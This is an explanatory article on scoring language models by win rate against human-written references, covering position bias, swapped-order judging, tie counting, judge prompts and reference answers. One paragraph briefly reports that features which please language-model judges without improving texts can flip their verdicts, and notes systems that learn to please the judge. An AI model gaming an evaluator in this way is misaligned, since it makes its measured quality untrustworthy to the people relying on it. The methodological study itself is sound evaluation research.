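# Win Rates Against Human-Written References, With Each Pair Judged in Both Orders

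## What does it mean to score a system by how often it beats a human-written text?

A win rate against human-written references is the share of tasks on which a judge considers a system's text better than a person's. To measure it, an evaluator gives the system tasks that people have already done, pairs each of its texts with the person's text for the same task, and asks the judge which is better. Researchers use the method mostly for summaries, reports, answers to open questions and other work that has no single correct result.

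In a post on the discussion site Reddit, a twenty-year-old man writes that he has a date tomorrow with a woman he met at a festival a few days ago. It is his first date ever, although he has been in a three-year relationship. They will cycle to the beach, and he wants to know what to bring and what to do there. Reddit users often add a short summary to a long post, labeled "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). His begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified." In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) print it next to a summary by one of their language models. The model's summary mentions a first ever date, the bicycles, the wish for tips and some nervous excitement, and ends with "Thanks!"

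Sensible readers could prefer either version. The man's own line conveys his panic, but "terrified" is stronger than anything in his post, and few readers would guess from "after 3 years in a relationship" that he has never been on a date. The model's version gets that fact right but includes an unnecessary thank-you. Both leave out that the two have already met.

The model's summary is the *candidate*, the text being evaluated. The man's summary is the *reference*, and the references for all the tasks make up the *reference set*, which stays the same for every system. The *judge* is the person or language model that picks the better text. Each text appears in one of two *slots*, first or second on the page. Judges tend to favour one slot regardless of which text is in it (position bias), so a careful evaluator asks the judge twice, swapping the texts the second time. The candidate has a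 *win* if the judge picks the model's summary in both orders, and a *loss* if the judge picks the man's in both. If the two verdicts conflict, evaluators usually record a *tie*.

### Why compare instead of grading

Some other ways to use a reference take less work. ROUGE, long the standard automatic score for summaries, counts the words or short runs of words that a summary shares with the reference, so a summary scores higher when it is closer to one person's wording. The full TL;DR about the beach has 21 words, and the model's summary contains 11 of them. A second model in the same paper, which had only learned to imitate people's summaries, wrote one that also contains 11. Changing "beach" to "bank" in the man's own TL;DR would keep 20 of the 21 words but get the couple's location wrong.

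Word-overlap scores such as ROUGE become less useful as systems improve. Stiennon and colleagues checked how often ROUGE picked the same summary as their paid human judges (labelers). The two agreed about 57% of the time on pairs from models trained to imitate human-written summaries, but only about 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, on pairs from the better models, which were trained on human preferences. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) also calls such scores ineffective for open-ended questions. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of language-model judges, makes the same point in milder words.

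The other obvious option is to drop the reference and ask a judge to score each response, but language models' scores bunch together. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that some judges gave even the worse response in a pair an average score between 7 and 8. It also reports that the most consistent judges still deviated from their usual rating about a quarter of the time. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), 67% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt received identical scores. When the researchers asked the judge to compare two responses directly, it almost always chose one as better, and its choices recovered differences that the coarse scores had hidden.

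Marks also change when the judge changes. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve language models grade 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, on its scale of 0 to 1000. The harshest and most lenient models differed by an average of 219 points on the same essays, and replacing a model with its successor moved the scores by as much as 133 points. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, kept a pool of machine-learning research proposals fixed and changed only the judge. Updating the open model Qwen raised the marks by about 0.3 standard deviations. The new version of Mistral-Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it still wrote a different and apparently sensible critique of each.

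Comparing two texts removes part of this problem. A judge that has become harsher is harsher on both texts, so the verdict stands. Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to fluctuate more than pairwise results for this reason, and *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes pairwise judgments as generally more stable and closer to human ones. But this protects only against a shift of the whole scale. If the new judge weighs qualities differently, the winner changes in some pairs. The Qwen update mostly shifted the scale, but 37% of the proposals in the top 30% still changed, presumably in part because of noise.

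In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found evidence against comparison. They gave texts features that appeal to language-model judges but don't make the texts better. Pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for absolute scores. Putting two texts side by side brings out small differences, including irrelevant ones. So comparison works best when two texts are close enough that they would get equal scores, and worst when a system has learned to please the judge.

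### Why the opponent is a person's text

This argument does not require a human opponent. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, compares each answer with one from the open model Llama-3.1-405B. Its developers hired people to write 4,258 answers, but the judge uses these only as a guide when comparing the two models' answers. *Tulu 3* (2024), which presents the same test, also describes the score as a win rate against a fixed baseline model.

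A saved set of model outputs is as fixed as a saved set of human ones, but the significance of beating it changes over time. A win over Llama-3.1-405B meant more in late 2024 than it does in late 2026, whereas the human-written summary of the beach date is as good or bad as it ever was. Researchers also often choose one of their own models as the opponent. A high win rate then shows that the new method improved on the old one, but both may still write poor summaries. A win rate against human references is simple to interpret as how often the judge prefers the system's text to what a person wrote. It is harder to say whether a rate near one half amounts to matching people.

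The fixed human-written references can also be used to check the judges. Stiennon and colleagues worried about "labeler drift", a slow change in what their labelers counted as a good summary. In most batches, they therefore included comparisons between the same kind of baseline summaries and the references, and tracked how often the references won. A change in that rate would have suggested that the labelers' standards had shifted, but it stayed roughly constant. Sunkavalli similarly recommends checking language-model graders by having them rescore a fixed set of essays at regular intervals.

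The same design works for longer texts. *SurveyBench* (2025) shows a judge a machine-written academic survey and a good human-written one, and OpenAI's GDPval benchmark makes a similar comparison with work by experienced professionals.

### From paid labelers to language models

Much of the later work is modeled on the 2020 Reddit study by Stiennon and colleagues. They started with about three million posts and their TL;DRs and filtered them down to 123,169. They kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), so that length would not decide too many comparisons. Labelers first wrote down what they took each summary to mean, without having seen the post. Then they chose between the two summaries on a nine-point confidence scale. Usually one labeler judged each pair, and any two labelers agreed with each other a little under three quarters of the time.

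The researchers trained one group of models to imitate the human summaries. They trained another group further, using reinforcement learning, to produce summaries that labelers preferred. Labelers preferred the summaries of a small model from the second group to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times its size. The best model had an even higher win rate, but its summaries were longer than the references. Correcting for length lowered its win rate by about five points, to roughly 65%.

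Human judging was expensive. The training comparisons alone took thousands of hours of labelers' time, and anyone testing a new model would have had to hire people again. From 2023 researchers increasingly used language models as judges instead. Zheng and colleagues named the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" that year and reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences on chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to judge outputs against the Reddit references. Its new training method, DPO, reached a win rate of about 61%, compared with 57% for PPO, the reinforcement-learning method used in the 2020 work.

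The set-up has hardly changed since. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) still has GPT-4 compare a model's summaries with the original TL;DRs. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) use a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, as the judge on 2,048 test posts from the same source. They shuffle the order of the two texts instead of judging each pair twice.

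### Who judged, what the references were, how ties counted

What a win rate means depends partly on who judged the pairs. The 61% of 2020 and the 61% of 2023 both come from summaries of Reddit posts, but trained labelers judged the first set and GPT-4 judged the second, so the match between them means very little. The wording of the judge's instructions also matters. When Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO directly with PPO, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 47% of the time under a simple prompt and 54% under one that also asked which summary was more concise. Human judges chose them 58% of the time, so relying on the simple prompt would have led to the wrong winner.

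The gap can be far larger. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first. On the Elo scale used in chess, a language-model judge rated the same reviews 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's reviews 2490.

A win rate depends on the task and the references. In 2020, a model that is tiny by present standards beat the Reddit summaries about two times in three. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested five far stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the human references beat them in 66 to 90% of comparisons when people ranked the summaries and in 70 to 95% when language models did. The results differ because the tasks and references changed, not because models became worse at summarizing. The Reddit references are lines that people typed under their own posts, while the 2026 references came from five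 datasets that include very long documents, science news and texts in 24 languages.

References can also be bad. On a standard collection of news articles, Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers preferred the first three sentences of the article to the reference summary. They examined the 20 of 143 cases where the preference was strongest. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. This is probably because the references were highlights from the news sites, often written by editors for readers who had already seen the headline.

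Sometimes a language model wrote the reference. In their dialogue test, Rafailov and colleagues used whichever of two model-written replies a person had preferred. Banerjee and colleagues compare their summaries with the "chosen" summary in each pair of the Reddit preference data. Fewer than half of the pairs in the training part of those data contain a human-written summary, so the chosen one may well be machine-written.

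The win rate also depends on how ties are counted. Suppose a candidate has 55 wins, 15 ties and 30 losses in 100 pairs. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), a study of simulated questions from judges in court, defines a strict win rate that counts only outright wins, which here is 55%. The half-credit win rate gives half a point for each tie and comes to 62.5%. The decisive win rate leaves ties out, so it is 55 out of 85, or about 65%. *HREF* counts a tie as a win, which gives 70%.

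When ties are common, the way they are counted can make a system look much better or worse. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) compares several training methods with standard DPO on the Reddit task, so the opponent here is another model's output. In one condition, a method called IPO has a win rate of 11%. The paper also gives a score based on wins minus losses, which together with the win rate implies that IPO lost only about 24% of the comparisons and tied the other 64%. Counting each tie as half a win raises its win rate to 43%.

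## How is a single comparison set up, from the task to the verdict?

The evaluator first chooses the tasks, and the win rate applies only to the kinds of work they cover. Collections of real user requests can be unevenly spread across categories. WildBench, for example, has 16 tasks in its smallest category. *HREF*, the instruction-following test, has more than a hundred tasks in each of eleven categories, from brainstorming to fact checking. Its developers keep the main test set private so that nobody can train a model on it.

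Next, the evaluator chooses the references, either by hiring people to write them or by taking existing texts, like the Reddit summaries. The evaluator should fix this set before looking at any candidate. Otherwise they may be tempted to drop a reference that makes a favorite system look bad.

Each system then does every task with the same instructions and settings. One setting is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. In the Reddit tests by Rafailov and colleagues, the PPO model did best at temperature zero, and at high temperatures it could do as badly as its base model.

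The judge should not know who wrote which text, so the evaluator removes names and giveaway phrases ("As an AI model...") and labels the texts A and B. In a small human study in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), for example, reviewers saw the full instruction, a checklist and two anonymous responses in random order. Length and formatting can still reveal which text is machine-written.

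### Filling the prompt and reading the answer

Here is an invented example. A swimming pool has put up a notice, and the task is to summarize it. An employee wrote the reference and a language model wrote the candidate. The evaluator uses this template:

```
Here are a notice and two summaries of it. Which summary is
more useful to someone who has not read the notice?

Notice: [notice]
Summary A: [first text]
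Summary B: [second text]

Compare the summaries in one sentence. On the next line,
write only "A" or "B".
```

In the first call, the candidate goes in the first slot:

```
Here are a notice and two summaries of it. Which summary is
more useful to someone who has not read the notice?

Notice: The pool will close at 3 p.m. on Friday so that engineers can repair the heating. It will reopen at 8 a.m. on Saturday. Friday evening lessons will move to Sunday.
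Summary A: The pool will close early on Friday for heating repairs, and evening lessons will take place on Sunday instead.
Summary B: Pool shuts at 3 on Friday, reopens at 8 on Saturday. Friday lessons move to Sunday.

Compare the summaries in one sentence. On the next line,
write only "A" or "B".
```

In the second call, the two summaries change places and everything else stays the same:

```
Here are a notice and two summaries of it. Which summary is
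more useful to someone who has not read the notice?

Notice: The pool will close at 3 p.m. on Friday so that
engineers can repair the heating. It will reopen at 8 a.m. on
Saturday. Friday evening lessons will move to Sunday.
Summary A: Pool shuts at 3 on Friday, reopens at 8 on Saturday.
Friday lessons move to Sunday.
Summary B: The pool will close early on Friday for heating
repairs, and evening lessons will take place on Sunday instead.

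Compare the summaries in one sentence. On the next line,
write only "A" or "B".
```

The second call has to be a fresh one, so that the judge cannot see its earlier answer and stick to it.

A program reads the letter on the last line of each answer and converts it back to the text it stood for. "A" followed by "B" means the judge chose the candidate both times, which is a win. "B" followed by "A" is a loss. Two As or two Bs are a *reversal*, in which the judge picked the same slot twice and so chose a different text each time. The conversion is necessary because a candidate that won every comparison would get an "A" in the first order and a "B" in the second, so counting the As would give it a win rate of only 50%.

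Sometimes the judge refuses to choose or answers "both". The evaluator needs a rule for this beforehand, such as asking once more and recording the verdict as missing if the judge still doesn't choose. Silently dropping these pairs can distort the win rate if the judge tends to fail on one kind of text.

Asking the judge to write a comparison before giving its verdict letter makes verdicts easier to check, but it may not make them better. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested eleven open models as judges on five datasets in which people had already marked the better answer. The judges picked the same answer as people 72.3% of the time with a plain prompt and 71.2% when they had to explain their reasoning first, which is no real difference.

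It also helps to save the raw answers and the exact version of the judge, because rerunning the test may not reproduce the same answers. In *Language Model Council*, Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024) repeatedly gave 20 models the same few comparisons. Even at temperature zero, only 13 always returned the same verdict.

### One reference, several references or a pool

The simplest design has one reference per task. If a task has several references, the evaluator can judge the candidate against each of them. In a third design, the evaluator draws opponents for each task from a shared pool of human-written texts. The table gives the number of judge calls for one system on N tasks, with K opponents per task and each pair judged in both orders.

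| Design | What a win means | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|
| One reference per task | The candidate beat one person's text for this task | 2N |
| K references per task | The candidate beat one of K texts for this task | 2NK |
| Shared pool, K draws per task | The candidate beat a text that a person wrote for a similar task | 2NK |

For 500 tasks, one reference each means 1,000 calls and four references each mean 4,000.

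With a single reference, the result depends heavily on who wrote it, and a carelessly written reference gives the candidate an easy win. Averaging over several references reduces this effect and estimates how often the system beats a randomly chosen writer from the group. Beating all the writers is much harder. If a system is exactly as good as the writers and the judge always ranks texts consistently, it will beat each of four references half the time but all four only one time in five. Evaluators who use several references therefore need to state whether they counted wins against each reference or wins against all of them. Extra references also do not replace extra tasks, because all the comparisons on a task share the same candidate text, and one bad text can lose four comparisons at once.

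A pool reduces the number of references people have to write, since one text can serve as the opponent for many tasks. But it only makes sense if texts written for different tasks are comparable, as two poems about longing might be. Summaries of two different notices can't sensibly be compared. If the evaluator wants to compare systems, each system's outputs should also be judged against the same texts drawn from the pool.

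Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, tried the pool design on 200 short Persian literary texts about hope, despair, longing, love and friendship. People wrote only half of these texts, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the rest. Each text was compared with opponents drawn at random from the others on the same theme. With such short texts and subjective judgments, the verdicts depended heavily on which opponent was drawn, and overall they were less reliable than scores for each text alone. The correlation between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's comparisons and people's preferences was 0.57 for the amount of detail in a text and 0.18 for overall creativity.

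A fixed opponent saves more calls as the number of systems grows. Comparing S systems with one reference on each of N tasks takes 2NS calls, while comparing every system with every other takes 2N calls for each of the S(S−1)/2 pairs. For 20 systems and 100 tasks, that is 4,000 calls against 38,000. Zhao and colleagues used the same shortcut with a language model as the shared opponent. As a compromise, *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) arranged the answers of six models in a circle and compared each with its two neighbors, which takes six pairs per prompt instead of fifteen.

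### What the judge may answer

The pool prompt above is a *forced choice*, in which the judge must pick A or B. The verdict records only which text the judge preferred, not how strongly. If the texts are equally good, the judge still has to pick one, and may do so based on the order in which they appear.

A judge that is allowed to answer "equal" can return a *declared tie*. A tie that the evaluator records because the two orders conflict is an *assigned tie*. Judges disagree about how close two texts must be to count as equal. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, people compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. In 63% of the disagreements between two people, one had called a tie and the other had picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.68 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). People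 also declare ties at very different rates. The human judges for *HREF* did so only 4.9% of the time.

Allowing "equal" as a third answer also complicates scoring, because the two orders can now produce nine combinations of answers instead of four. In some of these, the judge answers "equal" once and picks a winner once. Zhao and colleagues classify these cases as inconsistent, though they are much milder conflicts than a reversal. Even the scoring of a declared tie can be unclear. The *HREF* paper counts it as a full win in one passage and as half a win in another.

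Graded answers also record how strong the preference is. Reviewers in the creative-writing study chose between "A clearly better", "A slightly better", "tie" and the same two options for B. Zhao and colleagues used four grades without a tie and counted each strong verdict as three wins. The finer scale seems to make verdicts somewhat less reliable. In their trial run, swapping the texts left the verdict unchanged 91% of the time with a coarse scale but only 80% with a graded one, although the trial used just three responses to a single dilemma. In the main experiment, judges that often gave strong verdicts tended to be worse at telling the models apart. Claude 3 Opus gave strong verdicts 0.1% of the time and was the second best of the twenty judges at distinguishing the models.

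The evaluator can also look at the *preference probability*. Before a language model writes "A" or "B", it assigns a probability to each, and with some models the evaluator can read these probabilities. Suppose the judge gives the candidate 0.9 when it appears first and 0.3 when it appears second. Going by the letters alone, the evaluator would count this as a reversal, but the average of 0.6 still favors the candidate.

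That only helps if the probabilities reflect real doubt, and often they don't. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had models choose the more relevant of two search results in both orders. On about 75% of the pairs with conflicting verdicts, the judge's confidence was above 0.95 both times. Averaging 0.97 and 0.03 gives 0.5, and the evaluator learns only that the verdict reversed.

Models trained specifically to compare texts can do better. *PEAR* (2026) presents a metric that takes a sentence and two translations of it and returns a number. A positive number favors the first translation, a negative number favors the second, and a number near zero means they are about equally good. An older metric, MT-Ranker, only predicts which translation is better, so it can't show a tie or how much better one translation is. PEAR scores the pair in both orders, subtracts the second score from the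 first, and halves the result. If the candidate is ahead by 0.4 when it comes first, and the reference is ahead by 0.2 when it comes first, the result is (0.4 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.1 in the candidate's favor.

PEAR's training penalizes the model when swapping the two translations does not simply flip the sign of its score. The penalty seems to have worked, since using both orders instead of one raised the smaller model's average agreement with human ratings only from 69.4 to 69.6.

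PEAR normally compares two systems' translations, but it also has a reference-anchored mode, in which a human translation replaces one of the two. Each system's score is then the average amount by which it beats or falls short of the human translations. This requires only S scores for S systems, instead of comparisons between all S(S−1)/2 pairs. PEAR's standing among the metrics compared hardly changed when the researchers replaced the human translations with the output of each of six translation systems in turn, even when that system was one that human raters had found far worse than the rest.

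Zhao and colleagues had the opposite experience. They first used an older version of GPT-4 as the shared opponent, but it lost so often that the better models all had similar scores. They switched to a middling model, and the differences became much clearer. The verdict format probably explains part of this. Once two systems beat a weak opponent nearly every time, their win rates are almost the same, but PEAR can still record that one wins by more.

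### How much the wording matters

The judge's instructions can decide the outcome, as they did in the 2023 comparison of DPO with PPO. Rafailov and colleagues wrote two prompts, and under both GPT-4 must compare the summaries in one sentence and then must choose one. Under the simple prompt, GPT-4 judges which summary better covers the most important points of the forum post. The concise prompt adds the words "without including unimportant or irrelevant details" and a statement that a good summary is "both precise and concise". The researchers wrote the concise prompt because GPT-4 favored long, repetitive summaries more than people did when given the simple one.

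Both prompts were tested on summaries from three sources. Each summary was compared with one from the PPO model at temperature zero, rather than with the human-written reference. The first three columns of numbers give the win rates against the PPO model, and the last three give how often two judges chose the same summary.

| Summaries from | Simple prompt | Concise prompt | People | Simple prompt and people agree | Concise prompt and people agree | People agree with each other |
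|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47% | 54% | 58% | 70% | 67% | 65% |
| Imitation-trained model | 27% | 32% | 43% | 77% | 79% | not measured |
| PPO at high temperature | 13% | 12% | 17% | 86% | 85% | 87% |

The concise prompt brings GPT-4's win rate closer to people's in the first two rows, but it does not make GPT-4 clearly better at predicting individual choices. On the DPO summaries, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly less often with the concise prompt than with the simple one. A win rate can become more accurate even as agreement falls, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. An evaluator testing a prompt should therefore check the individual verdicts as well as the total. Even with the concise prompt, GPT-4 preferred the imitation-trained model 11 points less often than people did, which is a large error.

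To test on news as well, the researchers kept the concise prompt and changed only "forum post" to "news article". DPO's win rate against the human-written references was 36%, compared with about 61% on Reddit. The drop isn't evidence against the prompt, because the model was trained on Reddit posts and the news references were of a different kind.

Wording mattered less in *HREF*, which turned the guidelines for its human judges into the prompt for the language model. With that prompt, the model agreed with people 68.4% of the time. Three other prompts, with different guidelines or examples, reached 65.6% to 66.3%. But the scores they produced for 33 models correlated with the original scores at 0.95 or higher. A clumsy prompt may do little harm when the systems are far apart but still lead to the wrong winner when they are close, as DPO and PPO were.

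Agreement between a model judge and a human also depends on what the prompt asks. In the creative-writing study, a language model and a human reviewer favored the same side in 63% of pairs when asked which response followed the instructions better, but in only 40% when asked which was better creative writing. The latter is little better than chance once their usual judging tendencies are taken into account. These figures are rough because they come from only 30 pairs.

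### The reference as a guide

A human-written answer can also help the judge without being one of the two answers compared. *HREF* includes 4,258 human-written answers, which are used to choose between two models' answers. The judge sees the human answer in seven of the eleven categories, but not in brainstorming or summarization. In the other two categories, a simpler program picks the model answer closer in meaning to the human one.

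The developers chose this mixture after collecting human verdicts on 1,752 pairs of answers, four for each pair. These people did not see the human-written answer either. Showing that answer to GPT-4 raised its agreement with them from 59.4% to 62.6%, the largest gain for any judge. The best judge, Llama-3.1-70B, improved from 66.2% to 67.9%, and the smallest got worse. The final mixture reached 69.4%, above the 67.0% agreement among the people. But the developers had chosen the best method for each category on the same data, so the 69.4% is probably a little too high.

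The human answer helped most when good answers could vary little. For questions whose answer was in a supplied passage, it raised Llama's agreement with people from 64.8% to 73.0%. For brainstorming, it lowered agreement from 65.3% to 62.5%, presumably because one person's list of ideas is a bad guide for judging other good lists.

The developers also tried comparing the models' answers directly with the human-written ones. All four judges strongly preferred the models' answers, probably because of their style, and the developers concluded that the human texts were more useful as guides than as competing answers.

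Later work suggests that a judge needs instructions for using a reference answer. Shi and colleagues gave their eleven judges reference answers, mostly from GPT-4o rather than people. With *HREF*'s prompt for judging with a reference, average accuracy over both orders was 74.8%. It reached 79.1% with a more explicit prompt to check facts against the reference and penalize material that goes beyond it. Their best prompt without a reference reached 73.7%, so most of the improvement came from the reference and the instructions for using it. Weak judges gained the most. Llama-3-8B rose from 60.1% with the plain prompt to 77.5%, while Llama-3.1-70B rose only from 85.2% to 85.9%. In a small follow-up, references edited by people improved stronger judges as well.

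In a third use, the reference is an answer key and only one response is judged. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a language model rates how closely the response matches the reference, giving 0 for no match, 2 for a partial match and 4 for an exact match. It does this twice, with the two texts in different orders, and the ratings are averaged and rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a 4 and a 2 become 0.75. The method swaps the order as pairwise judging does, but it measures agreement with the reference rather than which text is better, so a response that improves on the reference can lose points for being different.

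Guides and answer keys can mislead a judge. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had language models look for errors in texts. On news summaries, seeing the original article made the judge's complaints much more accurate, but adding a correct reference summary beside it removed 82% of that gain. The judge may have treated acceptable differences from the reference as errors. A reference helped on questions with a single right answer, but a judge may ignore it even there. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked judges to grade by them. The judges often relied on what they already knew instead, and changing the prompt did not solve the problem.

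## How much does the order of presentation change the verdict?

When the two texts are swapped, the most consistent judges measured so far give conflicting verdicts on about 2 to 4% of pairs, and the least consistent do so on more than half. The rate depends on the judge, on how hard the texts are to tell apart, and on whether the judge may answer "equal".

*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to judge its own answers against those of Vicuna-13B, a small open model. Changing only the order of the answers could make Vicuna-13B win on 66 of 80 questions.

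Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of order more systematically the same year. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice, which produced pairs of similar quality, and showed each pair to three judges in both orders. They counted a judge as consistent on a pair if it preferred the same answer both times or called a tie both times.

| Judge | Consistent | Favored the first slot | Favored the second slot |
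|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

Some of Claude-v1's bias came from the label on the answer. When the researchers renamed the assistants in the prompt, its consistency rose to 56.2% and it tended to favor the second answer instead. They concluded that it tended to favor whichever answer was labeled "Assistant A".

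This was a hard test because even people could not always tell the answers apart. Order mattered less when GPT-4 compared answers from different models. It was consistent on 67.5% of pairs from GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, and on 98.8% of pairs from GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B, a base model not trained for conversation. Consistency also varied by subject, at 36% on humanities questions and 42% on writing but 86% on math and coding.

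A judge that gives the same verdict in both orders can still be wrong. Zheng and colleagues note that judges were often mistaken on the math questions even though their verdicts were consistent. Adding three sample judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%, but its agreement with people stayed about the same.

### Telling position bias from chance

Language models sometimes give different answers to the same prompt, so a conflict between two verdicts doesn't prove that the judge favors a slot. Suppose a judge prefers the employee's summary of the pool notice 90% of the time in either slot. Its two verdicts will then conflict in 18% of cases (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even though it has no position bias.

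To measure the effect of order, the evaluator also has to repeat the call with the responses in the same order. If the verdicts from these identical calls conflict 18% of the time, as they do after a swap, swapping made no difference. If they conflict only 2% of the time, the order causes most of the conflicts.

In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) defined three measures for this purpose and applied them to 15 judges in more than 150,000 judgments. The first, *repetition stability*, measures how consistently a judge answers the same prompt. The researchers gave the judge each prompt three times, calculated the share of responses that matched its most frequent answer, and averaged that share over all the prompts. A judge that never changed its answer would score 1, and one that chose at random between two options would average 0.75, so a score of 0.8 is poor.

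*Position consistency* is the share of pairs on which the verdict stays the same after a swap. *Preference fairness* gives the direction of the conflicts, from −1 if the judge always picks the first slot to +1 if it always picks the second. An "equal" in one order and a winner in the other counts as a lean toward the winner's slot. The formula multiplies the number of conflicts in each direction by that direction's share of all conflicts, but it simplifies to a plain difference. With *p* conflicts that favor the first slot and *r* that favor the second, out of *n* pairs:

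```
preference fairness = [r × r/(r + p) − p × p/(r + p)] / n
                    = (r − p) / n
```

A score near zero can therefore mean that the judge rarely contradicts itself, or that it does so often but equally in both directions.

One half of the experiment is close to a test against human references. On DevBench, a set of software-development tasks, each model's work faced a human-written solution, and the judge could declare a tie. These are the results for five of the judges:

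| Judge | Repetition stability | Position consistency | Preference fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.99 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

GPT-4's stability of 0.97 over three trials implies that two identical calls conflict about 6% of the time. When the order was swapped, its verdicts conflicted on 17% of pairs, so random variation between calls explains only some of those conflicts. Claude 3 Haiku was consistent on fewer than a quarter of the pairs, and nearly all its conflicts favored the solution shown second. A win rate based on its verdicts in one order would mostly have reflected the human solution's position in the prompt.

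The lean also changed with the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned toward the second slot on DevBench but had almost no lean on MT-Bench, the question set from Zheng and colleagues. An evaluator therefore can't measure a judge's lean on one kind of task and subtract it from the results on another.

The gap between swapped and identical calls can be much larger. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026), five judges compared pairs of edited images made from the same picture and instruction. Although the judges could answer "Tie", Qwen3.5-Plus reversed its preference on 60.9% of pairs after a swap, and on 10.5% when it saw the same pair again in the same order. A related model, Qwen3-VL-32B, reversed its preference on 45.5% of pairs after a swap and 1.2% on identical calls.

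Qwen3.5-Plus seems to have made little use of the images. When people had a clear preference, its verdicts in the original order matched theirs 49.9% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The texts in a summary comparison give a judge different information to use, so the 60.9% figure is better treated as a warning than as an estimate for written work.

Two judges can also have similar conflict rates for different reasons. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and repeated the calls for 17 of them. On MT-Bench, swapping the order changed 18.9% of verdicts for Qwen 3 8B and 18.1% for MiniMax M2.7. But Qwen's verdicts hardly ever changed between identical calls. Its agreement with itself was 0.992, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.888 for MiniMax. The paper also reports a lean toward one slot of 0.192 for Qwen and 0.020 for MiniMax. Qwen's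 figure looks too high for a judge with so few conflicts, perhaps because of how ties enter the calculation. Still, the difference in repeatability also suggests that Qwen's conflicts came from a consistent bias toward one slot, while MiniMax's often came from inconsistency between calls.

An evaluator who checked only whether each judge gave the same answer to two identical calls would have picked Qwen as the better judge. Repeating identical calls is a useful comparison for swapping the order, but it can't replace the swap.

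### When the texts are nearly alike

Length often gives one text an obvious advantage, which can hide the effect of order. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) therefore made the texts almost equally long before swapping their order. Four open models (GPT-OSS-120b, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-235B) each summarized 200 science articles that the *Guardian* published between July and October 2025, recent enough that the models were unlikely to have been trained on them.

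In the first drafts, the longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons. The researchers then set a target of one tenth of the article's length. A program counted the words and returned any draft that missed the target by more than 10%, along with only the size of the miss. After these revisions, the longer summary won about 57% of the time, and it was usually longer by a word or so.

The four summaries of each article make six pairs, or 1,200 pairs in all. Four judges compared every pair in both orders and had to choose a winner each time. They did this once with the article above the summaries and once with the article below them. The table shows how often each judge chose the summary in the same position in both orders, rounded to whole percentages.

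| Judge | Place of the article | First slot twice | Second slot twice | All reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | above | 52% | 1% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | below | 7% | 26% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | above | 11% | 17% | 28% |
| GPT-4o-mini | below | 10% | 36% | 46% |
| GPT-5-mini | above | 15% | 12% | 27% |
| GPT-5-mini | below | 8% | 40% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | above | 19% | 6% | 25% |
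| GPT-OSS-120b | below | 11% | 12% | 24% |

Moving the article changed the direction of the bias. The summary next to the article is the first one when the article is above the summaries and the second one when it is below. In seven of the eight rows, all but GPT-4o-mini with the article above, more reversals favored the summary next to the article. GPT-OSS-120b with the article below fits this pattern by only one point, which could easily be chance.

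DeepSeek-V3.1 shows the switch most clearly. With the article above the summaries, it almost never picked the second slot in both orders, but with the article below, it picked the second slot in both orders far more often than the first. A fixed preference for the first or last summary can't explain this, and the cause is unknown. In the pool prompt, the notice comes before the summaries, so a judge with this bias would favor Summary A.

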